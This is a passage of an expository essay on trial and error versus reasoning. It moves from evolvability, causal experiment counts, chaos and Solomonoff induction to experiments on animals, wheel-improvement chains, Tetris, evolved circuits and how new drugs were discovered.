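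Later work made the connection with evolution exact. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, what can evolve in Valiant's original model is exactly what a learner can find by asking only how well rules agree with the ideal. Feldman showed that evolution can do more if performance depends on the square of each error, so that large errors count disproportionately. If the range of conditions is fixed, evolution can then find everything that general statistical queries can, and the organisms' performance never has to fall. He regards this as evidence that evolution is more versatile than people had reason to suspect.

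Valiant's result is more about feedback than intelligence. Even a brilliant learner has the same difficulty with parity functions if it receives only averages, while an ordinary learner with 22 individual examples can solve the equations by hand. Biologists can't use the result to determine how many useful traits resemble parity functions. And a class of rules can count as evolvable in theory but need more generations than life on Earth has had.

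### When observation cannot decide

Reasoning from existing data cannot always decide between two explanations, because both may predict exactly the same observations. Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of coffee drinkers sleep badly, compared with 20 per cent of other people. Coffee may keep people awake, or bad sleepers may drink coffee because they are tired. An experimenter can find out which by tossing a coin to decide who drinks coffee.

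| Share of people who sleep badly | If coffee disturbs sleep | If bad sleep leads to coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Those who choose to drink coffee | 80% | 80% |
| Those who choose not to | 20% | 20% |
| Those who drink coffee because of the coin | 80% | 50% |
| Those who go without because of the coin | 20% | 50% |

A larger survey or a better analyst would not help without other information, such as which habit started first. Even a small experiment could distinguish a gap of 60 percentage points from no gap.

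*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments a researcher needs to find all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment she randomises some of the variables, for example by tossing a coin to decide who drinks coffee, and observes the rest. Randomising coffee reveals what coffee affects but hides what normally affects coffee drinking, because the coin has replaced the usual causes. If she randomises two variables together, she learns nothing about the relation between them. In the worst case, she has to test each pair twice, once randomising just the first variable and once randomising either just the second or neither.

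Suppose an experimenter wants to find the causal relations among N variables. If she can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough when N is greater than two. In the worst case she needs all of them, even if she uses each result to choose the next experiment. If she can randomise any number at once, she needs only about log₂(N) + 1. She randomises half of the variables first, then half of each group, and continues until every pair has been in an experiment that randomised one variable and not the other. She may also need to observe all the variables once without randomising any.

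For 64 variables, she needs 63 experiments if she randomises one variable at a time, 19 if she can randomise up to eight at once, and 7 if there is no limit. For a million variables, the number falls from 999,999 when she randomises one at a time to 20 with no limit. Good planning eliminates nearly all of the experiments, as it did with the million hypotheses, but in the worst case she still has to run a few.

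These counts depend on strong conditions. No unmeasured variable may affect two of the measured ones, the sample must be unbiased, and no variable may affect itself through others in a feedback loop. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, and that independence accurately reflects the causal structure. A real experiment may need thousands of people to come close to this, so 20 experiments could still require a great many trials.

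The worst case is often too pessimistic, though, because observation alone sometimes reveals the direction of a cause. Suppose a gardener's sprinkler runs on a fixed timer, so rain and the sprinkler are independent. Among wet lawns, however, those that had no rain are more likely to have had the sprinkler on. This pattern identifies the wet lawn as an effect of both. The worst case arises when every variable is directly connected to every other, because then there are no such clues.

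### Chaos and the cost of prediction

Knowing all the causes may not be enough to predict a result, because in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 whenever the result is at least 1. An error in the starting number doubles at each step, so each prediction is one bit less precise than the last. Someone who knows the starting number to within a millionth can predict nothing useful after about 20 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately gives her only about ten more.

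Chaos makes single trials less useful too. Running such a system once shows how that run ended, but the next run will start from a slightly different number and may end anywhere. Taking new measurements along the way helps more. If someone measures the number to within a millionth every ten steps, the error never grows much beyond a thousandth. Similarly, a driver who keeps correcting the steering doesn't need to predict the whole journey. Averages can also remain predictable when individual results aren't. From almost any starting number, this procedure gives results below 0.1 about a tenth of the time.

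In other cases a prediction is possible but takes more resources than a trial. In general, an exact simulation of 50 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, must track about 10¹⁵ numbers. For 300 particles, it would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore simulate simplified models, which need less computing but may give wrong results. A laboratory can let a real sample with far more particles settle into its final state and then measure it.

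Wolfram makes the related point that even someone who has a complete computer program can find it very difficult to predict what it will do. Often the only practical way to find out is to have a computer carry out every step, because no theory gives the answer more directly.

### How well an ideal reasoner could do

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as his standard for the perfect use of data. Ray Solomonoff, the American mathematician who invented the method, also proved a limit on its total error.

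The argument is simplest if the data follow a fixed rule with no randomness. The reasoner gives every program that could generate the data an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. If the programs are written in a suitable format, the weights add up to at most 1. The reasoner then predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. After each wrong prediction, it discards the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the remaining weight can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the reasoner can make at most 1,000 errors, however long the data continue.

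If the data are partly random, the reasoner can at best learn the right probabilities. Let pₜ be the true probability that bit number t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let qₜ be the reasoner's estimate. Solomonoff's bound is

Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K,

where the sum runs over all the bits, E is the average over possible data, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. With K = 1,000, the total squared error is at most about 347, even over an endless sequence.

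The bound supports Yudkowsky's claim that people waste most of their data, since a short program can generate an enormous variety of observations. But the ideal reasoner still needs data to rule out false hypotheses, and the bound can't be used to work out when its errors will end. The bound also applies only to predicting data that the reasoner passively receives. With enough answers from the coffee survey, the reasoner would predict new answers as well as anyone could, but it might still not know whether giving up coffee would improve people's sleep.

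Nobody can build this reasoner, however fast computers become, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce the next bit and which run forever without producing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A computer could approximate the method by considering only short programs and stopping each one after a fixed time. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to check them all.

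### Trial and error among many players

Prediction is especially difficult when other people are also learning, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Commuters who choose between routes know how long their own journeys take, but not which routes everyone else will use. At a Nash equilibrium, no commuter can do better by changing only their own route. Young (2008) proved in *Learning by Trial and Error* that players can spend nearly all their time at such an equilibrium even if they know nothing except their own past choices and payoffs.

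In some games, including simple models of traffic, players need only try something new occasionally and keep it if it raises their payoff. In others this can fail, because a good choice may turn bad when another player changes his. Young therefore gives each player four possible "moods". A content player usually repeats his current choice but sometimes experiments, and keeps the new choice only if it raises his payoff. If his payoff falls although he changed nothing, he becomes watchful and waits one round. If it stays low, he becomes discontented and tries choices at random until he eventually accepts one and is content again. If his payoff rises although he changed nothing, he becomes hopeful, and if the rise lasts another round, he comes to expect the higher payoff.

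The proof requires the game to have at least one pure equilibrium, in which every player makes a definite choice instead of randomising. Any group of players must also be able to affect the payoff of somebody outside it. Under these conditions, the share of time the players spend at a pure equilibrium can be brought as close to 100% as one likes by making experiments rare enough. One well-chosen experiment can move the players away from a bad set of choices, but upsetting an equilibrium for long takes at least two, together or in close succession. If each player experiments in one round out of a hundred, the probability per round is of the order of 1/100 for a single experiment and 1/10,000 for a pair. The players therefore stay much longer at equilibria than elsewhere, though they never settle permanently.

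Young's theorem sets no limit on how long the players take to reach an equilibrium. Arieli and Young acknowledge in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that methods of this kind are very slow except in special cases, because the players repeatedly search the entire set of possible strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) discuss a version of exhaustive search in which players choose at random until they hit an equilibrium, and note that no single player can recognise one. Twenty drivers with two routes each have 1,048,576 possible combinations, the same number as the lock has settings. If only one is an equilibrium, drivers who choose at random once a day will take almost 2,900 years on average to hit it.

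A computer given every driver's journey time for every combination could check them all in about a second, but with a hundred drivers there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations. Computer scientists have proved that for games with a compact description, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one, even for two players whose payoffs are fully known.

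These results suggest that trial and error is also slow in the hardest games. A computer that has the payoffs can simulate Young's players, since their rule is simple. If they always reached an equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast way to solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The advantage of trial and error is that nobody has to collect the payoffs, because each driver learns his own journey time by driving. Hayek made a similar point about the knowledge a planning board would need.

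An equilibrium can also be a poor solution. Even when no driver can save time by being the only one to switch routes, a different set of routes could get all of them home sooner.

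## Experiments on how people and animals solve problems

A driver can find a quicker way home by trying several routes, without learning why it is quicker. Since the 1890s, psychologists have asked whether animals and people who get better at solving a problem have come to understand it or are only repeating what worked.

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, 30 the second, 90 the third, and about 7 after roughly two dozen attempts. Thorndike argued that a cat that had worked out the latch would suddenly become fast and stay fast. Because the times fell gradually and unevenly, he concluded that successful movements had become habits while useless ones had faded.

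The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, disagreed with Thorndike. An ape that had failed to reach a banana would sometimes pause, then stack boxes under it or join two sticks together, as if the answer had just occurred to it. Köhler called this insight. He objected that Thorndike's cats had no chance to understand the latch because they could not see how it worked. Bertrand Russell joked in 1927 that American researchers' animals rush about until they succeed by luck, while German researchers' animals sit still and think. He suspected that each researcher set problems to suit his own philosophy.

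Later studies traced much apparent insight to earlier experience. In 1945 Herbert Birch put food just out of reach of young chimpanzees and gave them a stick, and most of them failed to rake the food in. After three days with sticks to play with, they all did it quickly. In 1984 Robert Epstein and his colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When these birds found the banana out of reach and the box off to one side, they pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. Pigeons that lacked one of the skills failed. But nobody had rewarded the successful birds for combining the two skills, so their training explains the skills themselves better than how the birds combined them.

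Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, reported in 1949, connect the two kinds of behaviour. Each problem offered a choice between two objects, one of which always hid food. On the first few problems the monkeys improved slowly, like Thorndike's cats. After about 300 problems with different objects, they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95 per cent of the time, because the first trial gave them the one bit of information they needed, which object to pick. An observer who saw only the later problems would have credited the monkeys with insight.

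### A wheel that got faster

In April 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it any better. The device was a wheel that rolled about a metre down a sloping track in a laboratory in Lille. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels.

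Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin because they lower its moment of inertia. Weights set off-centre, towards the top and right, give it a better start because gravity helps turn it. These effects conflict, since moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin.

The team arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student chose five wheels on a computer, one at a time, and saw how fast each rolled. Everyone except the first in a chain also saw the last two wheels of the student before them, with their speeds. The students' pay depended on their own wheels and on the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good ones.

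The average speed on students' last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The best possible wheel ran at about 154, so the chains closed roughly seven-tenths of the gap between the first generation and the best possible speed. After their trials, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs differed in how close the weights were to the hub and five in how far they were off-centre. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. The team concluded that a technology can improve because people keep small gains, without understanding it better.

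The students did use intuition to guide their search, though. A chain tried 25 wheels, about one in 830 of those possible, and most were either balanced or heavier towards the top and right. The team acknowledged that these sensible intuitions sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore gives little support to Pagel's suggestion that people produce ideas almost at random. It tests whether understanding has to grow for the wheel to get faster.

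The flat scores are also less surprising given that each generation was a new person with only five trials, who passed on just two sets of positions and two speeds to the next student. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes this loss of information as a general feature of such chains. Someone working alone can remember everything she has tried, while a chain passes on only part of it. In Lille, students inherited earlier gains through the wheel settings but had to build their understanding from the beginning.

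### What happened when students passed on theories

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, although it was slightly better in the last generation than in the chains without theories.

Few of the theories were complete. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received correct advice about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 about setting them off-centre, and only 6 about both. The other 18 received nothing relevant. Students with the hub advice built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test pairs about the hub than students without a theory, but worse on the pairs about off-centre weights. Students with the off-centre advice showed the opposite pattern.

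The team argues that a theory limits what people try, and so what they can learn. Some students who inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels also knew more about the hub than about off-centre weights. The cook with a one-ingredient map was in a similar position, because keeping to the map could stop her from learning about the other ingredients. In Lille, the gain on one aspect of the wheel roughly cancelled the loss on the other. The team expects such theories to do more harm in a device with many aspects, where a better grasp of one is unlikely to make up for neglecting the rest.

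### Whether the test measured understanding

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, suspected the test was at fault. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he recalls noticing that students could answer "no difference" for any pair, and that this answer was always wrong. A score of 4.6 is better than the 3.3 someone would average by guessing among the three answers, but worse than the 5 they would average by ignoring "no difference" and tossing a coin for each pair.

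This flaw would have lowered scores in every generation, so it doesn't by itself explain why they stayed flat. It does make a real improvement harder to detect, and the test was already imprecise. The team's 95 per cent interval for the change per generation runs from −0.34 to 0.25 points, so between the first and fifth generations understanding could have fallen by as much as 1.4 points out of ten or risen by as much as one.

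In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle and replaced the test with two tests of 24 questions, none of which offered "no difference" as an answer. They also tested a control group that had never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with the wheels' speed. In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. Their wheels still improved, their understanding rose again, and the chains' solutions became more alike. The researchers take this as evidence that people reconstruct missing information by reasoning. But chains that merely kept faster wheels would also grow more alike if the fastest wheels resembled one another.

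A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and again found that wheels got faster (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They measured understanding with the ten Lille pairs, without the "no difference" answer, and by marking each written theory from 0 to 4. People with faster wheels did no better on the pairs, but their theories got higher marks.

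| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Change over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | Ten pairs of wheels, with "no difference" as a possible answer | None detected |
| Lyon | Two tests of 24 questions, without "no difference" | Rose |
| Gothenburg | Ten pairs of wheels, without "no difference" | Rose slightly |
| Gothenburg | Marks for written theories | Rose until the fourth generation |

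Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs test the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels but then have to compare drawings of them. That is plausible, but the marks for theories also have a weakness. Everyone in Gothenburg after the first generation inherited a theory and could get a better mark by copying it and adding a sentence. The marks fell in the fifth generation, whose members knew nobody would read what they wrote, which suggests that the marks also depend on effort.

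If the test was good enough, the Lille result refutes the claim that a device can improve only when its makers understand it better. The Lyon result shows that speed and understanding can also rise together. This could happen because understanding helps people build faster wheels, or because seeing faster wheels teaches them what makes a wheel fast. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some participants four unlabelled sliders and a score, without telling them that the sliders control a wheel. If these participants did as well as the others, physical reasoning would have contributed little.

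Högberg and colleagues doubt that any version of the experiment can reveal much about early human technology. The participants had learned physics at school and moved weights on a screen instead of by hand, and some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. These objections weaken conclusions about prehistoric bows and shelters more than they weaken the narrower finding that people can improve a device they only partly understand.

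### Judging by eye

Better evidence for reasoning comes from an experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015). People had five minutes to build a basket from 13 everyday materials, then carried as much rice in it as they could. Some people built six baskets alone. The others worked in chains of six and learned from one another in one of three ways: examining earlier baskets and hearing how much rice each had held, watching earlier builders at work, or getting spoken advice from people who had already built one.

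The weight of rice rose under all four arrangements, with no significant difference among them. Advice did make the baskets sturdier. After the first basket in each group, only one of 50 broke in the chains with advice, compared with 15 of 50 among people working alone.

The people who watched earlier builders are the most informative group here. Nobody told them how much rice the earlier baskets had held, and the tests took place behind a screen, so they could not choose building methods by their results. Yet in eight of their ten chains, the last basket carried more than the first. They must have judged by eye which methods were worth copying or changing, which is internal search. Zwirner and Thornton likewise suggest that people can work out how an object functions by looking at it, although they did not measure this ability directly.

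### Turning pieces in Tetris

In the video game Tetris, pieces fall one at a time, and the player turns and shifts each one to fit among those already at the bottom. A player could work out the best position in her head and then press only the keys needed to put the piece there. In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported that players turn pieces far more than this would require.

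Tetris players turn pieces on the screen because this is faster than imagining them turned. A quarter-turn on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds (about 200 to select the button and 100 for the turn), while imagining it takes about 1,000. Seeing a piece in all four orientations requires three quarter-turns, which take about 0.9 seconds on the screen and about 3 seconds in the mind.

To work out in her head whether a piece fits, a player has to picture it, turn it, hold the image steady and compare its outline with the gap. If she presses the key instead, the computer turns the piece and the screen keeps it in view, so she only has to make the comparison. Kirsh and Maglio called such a move an epistemic action, which a person takes to find something out or to make thinking easier. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings the person physically closer to the goal. Players also sometimes push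 a piece against the side wall and count columns from there, which makes it easier to drop the piece in the right place.

Turning a piece is internal search rather than trial and error, because the candidate solution is the piece's final position. The player commits to that position only when she lets the piece land, and until then she can undo every turn. The study therefore shows that good internal search can happen partly outside the head, and that its speed depends partly on equipment. An architect gets the same kind of help from moving cardboard walls around a model.

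Studies disagree on whether experts rely on these moves more than beginners do. Maglio and Kirsh reported in 1996 that extra turns increase with skill, while Marc Destefano, John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray reported in 2011 that they decrease with expertise. Expertise could reduce extra turns because someone who recognises at a glance where a piece belongs has no reason to turn it and look.

### People on rugged landscapes

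Gavetti and Levinthal gave their simulated firms rules to follow. Stephan Billinger, Nils Stieglitz and Terry Schumacher instead studied how people search a rugged landscape, where the effect of one choice depends on others. In their 2014 experiment, participants repeatedly chose a combination of ten features and saw its score. Some participants searched a smooth landscape and others a rugged one, but none could see the landscape's shape.

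After a success, people stayed close to the combination that had worked, and after failures they gradually changed more features at once. The ruggedness of the landscape affected how they searched only by changing how often they succeeded or failed, as it would for a searcher without a model.

Participants also stopped looking for small improvements too early. Suppose the features don't interact and a searcher has nine of the ten right. If she changes one feature at a time, she will find the last improvement within ten trials, but if she gives up after four failures, she will miss it 60 per cent of the time. If she then changes two features at once, she can't reach the best combination, because even if she corrects the wrong feature she spoils a right one. On a rugged landscape a larger change is sometimes necessary, as it was for the cook stuck at 5.20, but the searcher can't tell from a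 few failures whether she needs one.

In a 2017 study, the innovation researcher Oana Vuculescu described solvers who go beyond adapting to feedback and begin to make moves based on a model of the problem. After a bad cake, someone who only adapts will change more ingredients, while someone with a model also has an idea of which ones to change. The cook had such an idea when a disappointing cake made her suspect that shortening and egg powder clash.

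People seem to find it hard to draw such inferences from failures. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022), participants designed arrowheads on a computer by choosing features such as length, width and thickness. A hidden landscape and random noise determined each arrowhead's score, up to 1,000. Participants played three seasons of 30 hunts each. In the second and third, some could look at other people's designs that had scored higher than their own, and some at designs that had scored lower.

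| Designs that participants could see | Average score, season 2 | Average score, season 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 626 | 639 |
| Better ones as well | 822 | 797 |
| Worse ones as well | 638 | 627 |

Seeing better designs helped participants a great deal, while seeing worse ones hardly helped, even though participants spent as long looking at the failures as others did at the successes. The failures did contain useful information. Nakawake and Kobayashi programmed simulated hunters to reverse whatever change had made another hunter's arrowhead worse. In the third season, these hunters did better than simulated hunters who learned alone, but in the second season their advantage lasted only about ten hunts.

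People can copy a success without knowing why it works, but a failure helps them only if they can infer what to do instead. Taleb's catalogue of negative results might therefore do little for readers who only look through it, but more for a reader or computer program that reasoned about the entries.

### When understanding helped

Keeping what works can also prevent further improvement. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe an experiment in which chimpanzees that had solved a problem saw others solve it differently. The chimpanzees kept to their own method even when the new one would have brought a larger reward, whereas children switched. But children don't always understand what they copy. Unlike apes, they will imitate steps in a demonstration that have no effect on the result.

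Knowing why or where a method works matters most when conditions change. O'Madagain and Tomasello give the example of someone who learns to gut a fish through a small hole in the neck. If the technique works only on certain kinds of fish, she can't learn which ones from a demonstration on a single fish, and a teacher who could only demonstrate would have to go through them case by case. A rule such as "all flatfish can be prepared this way" makes that case-by-case work unnecessary.

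Suppose, similarly, that the experimenters had started the Lille wheel a quarter-turn further round, so that the spoke normally at the top was on the right. Students who knew that the off-centre weights belong at the top and right would have moved them to the spokes now in those positions, while students who knew only which settings had been fast would have begun with a slow wheel and needed new trials to correct it. The experimenters always started the wheel in the same position, so students had no chance to benefit from knowing where the weights belong.

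Students in Lille also had little to lose from errors. A student finished all five wheels and the test in about 20 minutes, saw each wheel's speed immediately, and lost at most a few euros on a bad wheel, so thinking could save very little. Russell's suspicion about animal experiments applies to these experiments too, because short tasks with safe, instant feedback suit trial and error.

Kayaks and hunting bows are harder to explain on either view. Their makers got slow feedback and faced serious risks, yet they produced very good designs without modern physics. Selection over many generations may explain much of the designs' quality, but some hunters would have drowned or come home without food in the process.

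## When models replace physical tests

A boat builder can test a kayak hull on a computer without putting a paddler at risk. Simulation saves physical trials only if the simulated hull behaves like a real one in the ways that matter on the water. A rough model may be enough to rule out a hull that would capsize at once, but picking the best of a thousand plausible hulls requires a much more accurate one.

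### Searches that needed the real thing

In the 1960s the German engineer Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted to shape a nozzle to get the most thrust from a jet of hot water, some of which flashes into steam on the way through. Nobody had a simulation of such a flow, so he had to test real nozzles. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains that he assembled them from conical pieces, with the inside diameter set at every 10 mm.

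Each new nozzle was a random variation on the best one so far. The number of pieces could vary, and each diameter either stayed the same or changed, usually by 2 mm and occasionally by 4 mm. An extra piece started with the same diameter as the piece it copied. If the new nozzle gave more thrust, Schwefel kept it; otherwise he went back to the old one. The method produced what TU Dortmund calls "astonishingly good results" and a "strange" shape.

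Schwefel and his fellow students in Berlin had already tried random changes on a problem whose answer they knew. They put a foldable plate in a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag, which is flat. When they adjusted one fold at a time, they always got stuck at an S-shape. They did better when they made small random changes to all the folds at once and kept only those that reduced the drag. An hour with a textbook would have replaced this experiment, but no textbook gave the best shape for the nozzle.

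The electronics researcher Adrian Thompson went further and used real trials even though a model existed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson wanted a circuit that would tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using only 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast for the tones, and many people thought it could not be done.

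A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured the output. It then bred the next 50 from the better ones by recombination and mutation. At first no circuit showed any ability, and the top scorer produced a constant voltage. By generation 4,100 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

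Feedback mattered here, as it did for the lock with clicking switches. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones, so a slight improvement raised the score slightly. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold.

When Thompson took the final circuit apart, he found that only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well, in one case far worse, when he fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Engineers normally model such a chip as a set of on-off switches. A search on that model would have treated these cells as useless and could not have found this circuit.

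The circuit's weakness came from the same source. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range of the experiment, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previous best circuit scored 7 per cent lower. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored full performance.

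A conventional designer gives up the effects that Thompson's circuit exploited so that she can predict her circuit's behavior on paper. She treats each part as a simple switch and limits how the parts affect one another. The result may take up more of the chip, but it should work on any chip of that type. Thompson proposed to get the same reliability by testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. These extra trials would substitute for knowledge that the designer's model already contains. He also believed that his circuit was much smaller than a human designer's would be, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

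### Counting drugs

Researchers have counted how many approved drugs came from phenotypic screening and how many from target-based discovery. In phenotypic screening, chemists test many compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful effect, without needing to know its cause. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe is involved in the disease, and then look for a compound that acts on it. Choosing the target is internal search because it relies on a theory of how the disease works.

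Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How Were New Medicines Discovered?*, examined drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008, focusing on first-in-class drugs, which act on the body in a way no earlier drug did. Of the first-in-class small-molecule drugs, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from work on a target, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. In 2014, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion, crediting 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to targets.

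| First-in-class drugs | Swinney and Anthony, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without one | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25, as a separate group | 34, of which 33 count as target-based |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

Much of the disagreement is about biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies. Researchers nearly always make them to act on a known target, so Eder's team counted them as target-based. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, their count of target-based drugs would have risen from 17 to 42, against 28 for the other approach.

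Eder's team reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds, and by that narrower definition it produced only eight of the 113 drugs. Another 25 came from work on substances with known effects, such as a plant extract that healers had used for centuries. Whether these 25 came from trial and error depends on whether earlier use, such as the healers', counts as part of the search.

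The longer period also matters, because target-based drugs lead even among small molecules in the later count, by 45 to 32. Subtracting the earlier count from the later one doesn't give the figures for 2009 to 2013, because the teams disagreed about individual drugs. At least seven of the 32 were approved after 2008, which leaves at most 25 for the earlier decade, but Swinney and Anthony found 28.

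Eder's team calculated that the median first-in-class drug took 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval. For a typical drug approved in 2003, that publication would date from about 1981, before chemists had most of the tools for target-based work. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay but saw no strong sign of it, because target-based drugs were not obviously catching up during the ten years they studied. The later approvals suggest that ten years was too short to show whether they were.

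The result is clearer for follower drugs, which act in the same way as an earlier drug. Swinney and Anthony counted 83 discovered from targets and 30 from phenotypic screening. One plausible reason is that patients' responses to the first drug of its kind test the theory. If blocking a protein has already helped people, chemists can rely on that part of the model and search for a better blocker. Without that evidence, they may find an excellent blocker for a protein that has little to do with the disease.

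For a third count, *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and concluded that only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs were discovered through target-based tests. But the literature goes back 150 years, and for most of that time nobody could run such tests. The figure is therefore more useful for describing where today's medicines came from than for choosing which method a company should now use.

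Like histories of invention, all three counts leave out the failures. They also don't neatly separate thinking from trying. Of the 45 target-based small molecules in Eder's count, 21 came from screening collections of compounds against the target, 18 from modifying compounds with known effects, and only six from rational design. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, nine work in ways that researchers still don't clearly understand.

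### A better test or more candidates

Every method in these counts relies on a stand-in for the patient. Killing bacteria in a dish is a real result, but it only predicts what a compound will do in a patient, just as the Pittsburgh cookies only predicted what diners in Mountain View would like. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked whether a drug company gains more from a better stand-in or from testing more compounds. They measure the quality of a test by its predictive validity, the correlation between the scores it gives candidates and how well those candidates would do in patients. A validity of 1 means the test ranks every candidate correctly, and 0 means its scores are no help in choosing between them.

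Suppose a company tests n compounds in the laboratory and takes forward the one with the highest score. If laboratory scores and quality in patients both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of that compound is

ρMₙ,

where Mₙ is the expected best of n draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Correlation with results in patients | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
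|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.95 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many compounds raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. The company gets the same improvement from the original thousand if it raises the correlation to 0.6. When the test is very poor, improving it helps far more than testing more compounds. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected quality, and a company that stayed at 0.1 would have to test about ten billion compounds to match it. Once the test is very good, testing more compounds helps more. At 0.9, testing ten times as many adds 0.55, which is more than the company gained by improving the test from 0.8 to 0.9.

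Scannell and Bosley used a different measure, the share of selected candidates that really work. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and can offset even a hundredfold change in the number tested. When the correlation was low, more testing helped very little. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would see a 0.1 difference in correlation as experimental noise and a tenfold increase in throughput as a great advance.

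They also modelled a company that uses several tests one after another. In their example, a tenth of the candidates would work and each test passes the top tenth. With four tests and correlations of 0.9, the company has to screen 22 candidates for every good one it finds, and 91 per cent of those it selects are good. If the correlations are all 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and only 48 per cent of those it selects are good. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 also does better than three tests with correlations of 0.6.

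An extra test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly predicts how candidates perform in patients, because candidates then pass it for the wrong reasons. Two laboratory tests may well agree because they share a flaw, and a company that treats their agreement as confirmation will be too confident in both.

The inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, although chemists could by then make hundreds of times as many compounds and sequence DNA more than a billion times as fast. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that costs rose because the industry used up its best tests. In their view, a test that predicts well leads to good drugs and is then no longer needed for that disease, while a poor test fails to produce a cure and so stays in use for decades. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell,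 Bosley and colleagues, gives stomach acid tests as an example of good tests that are no longer needed, and the cell lines used in cancer research as an example of poor ones that remain in use.

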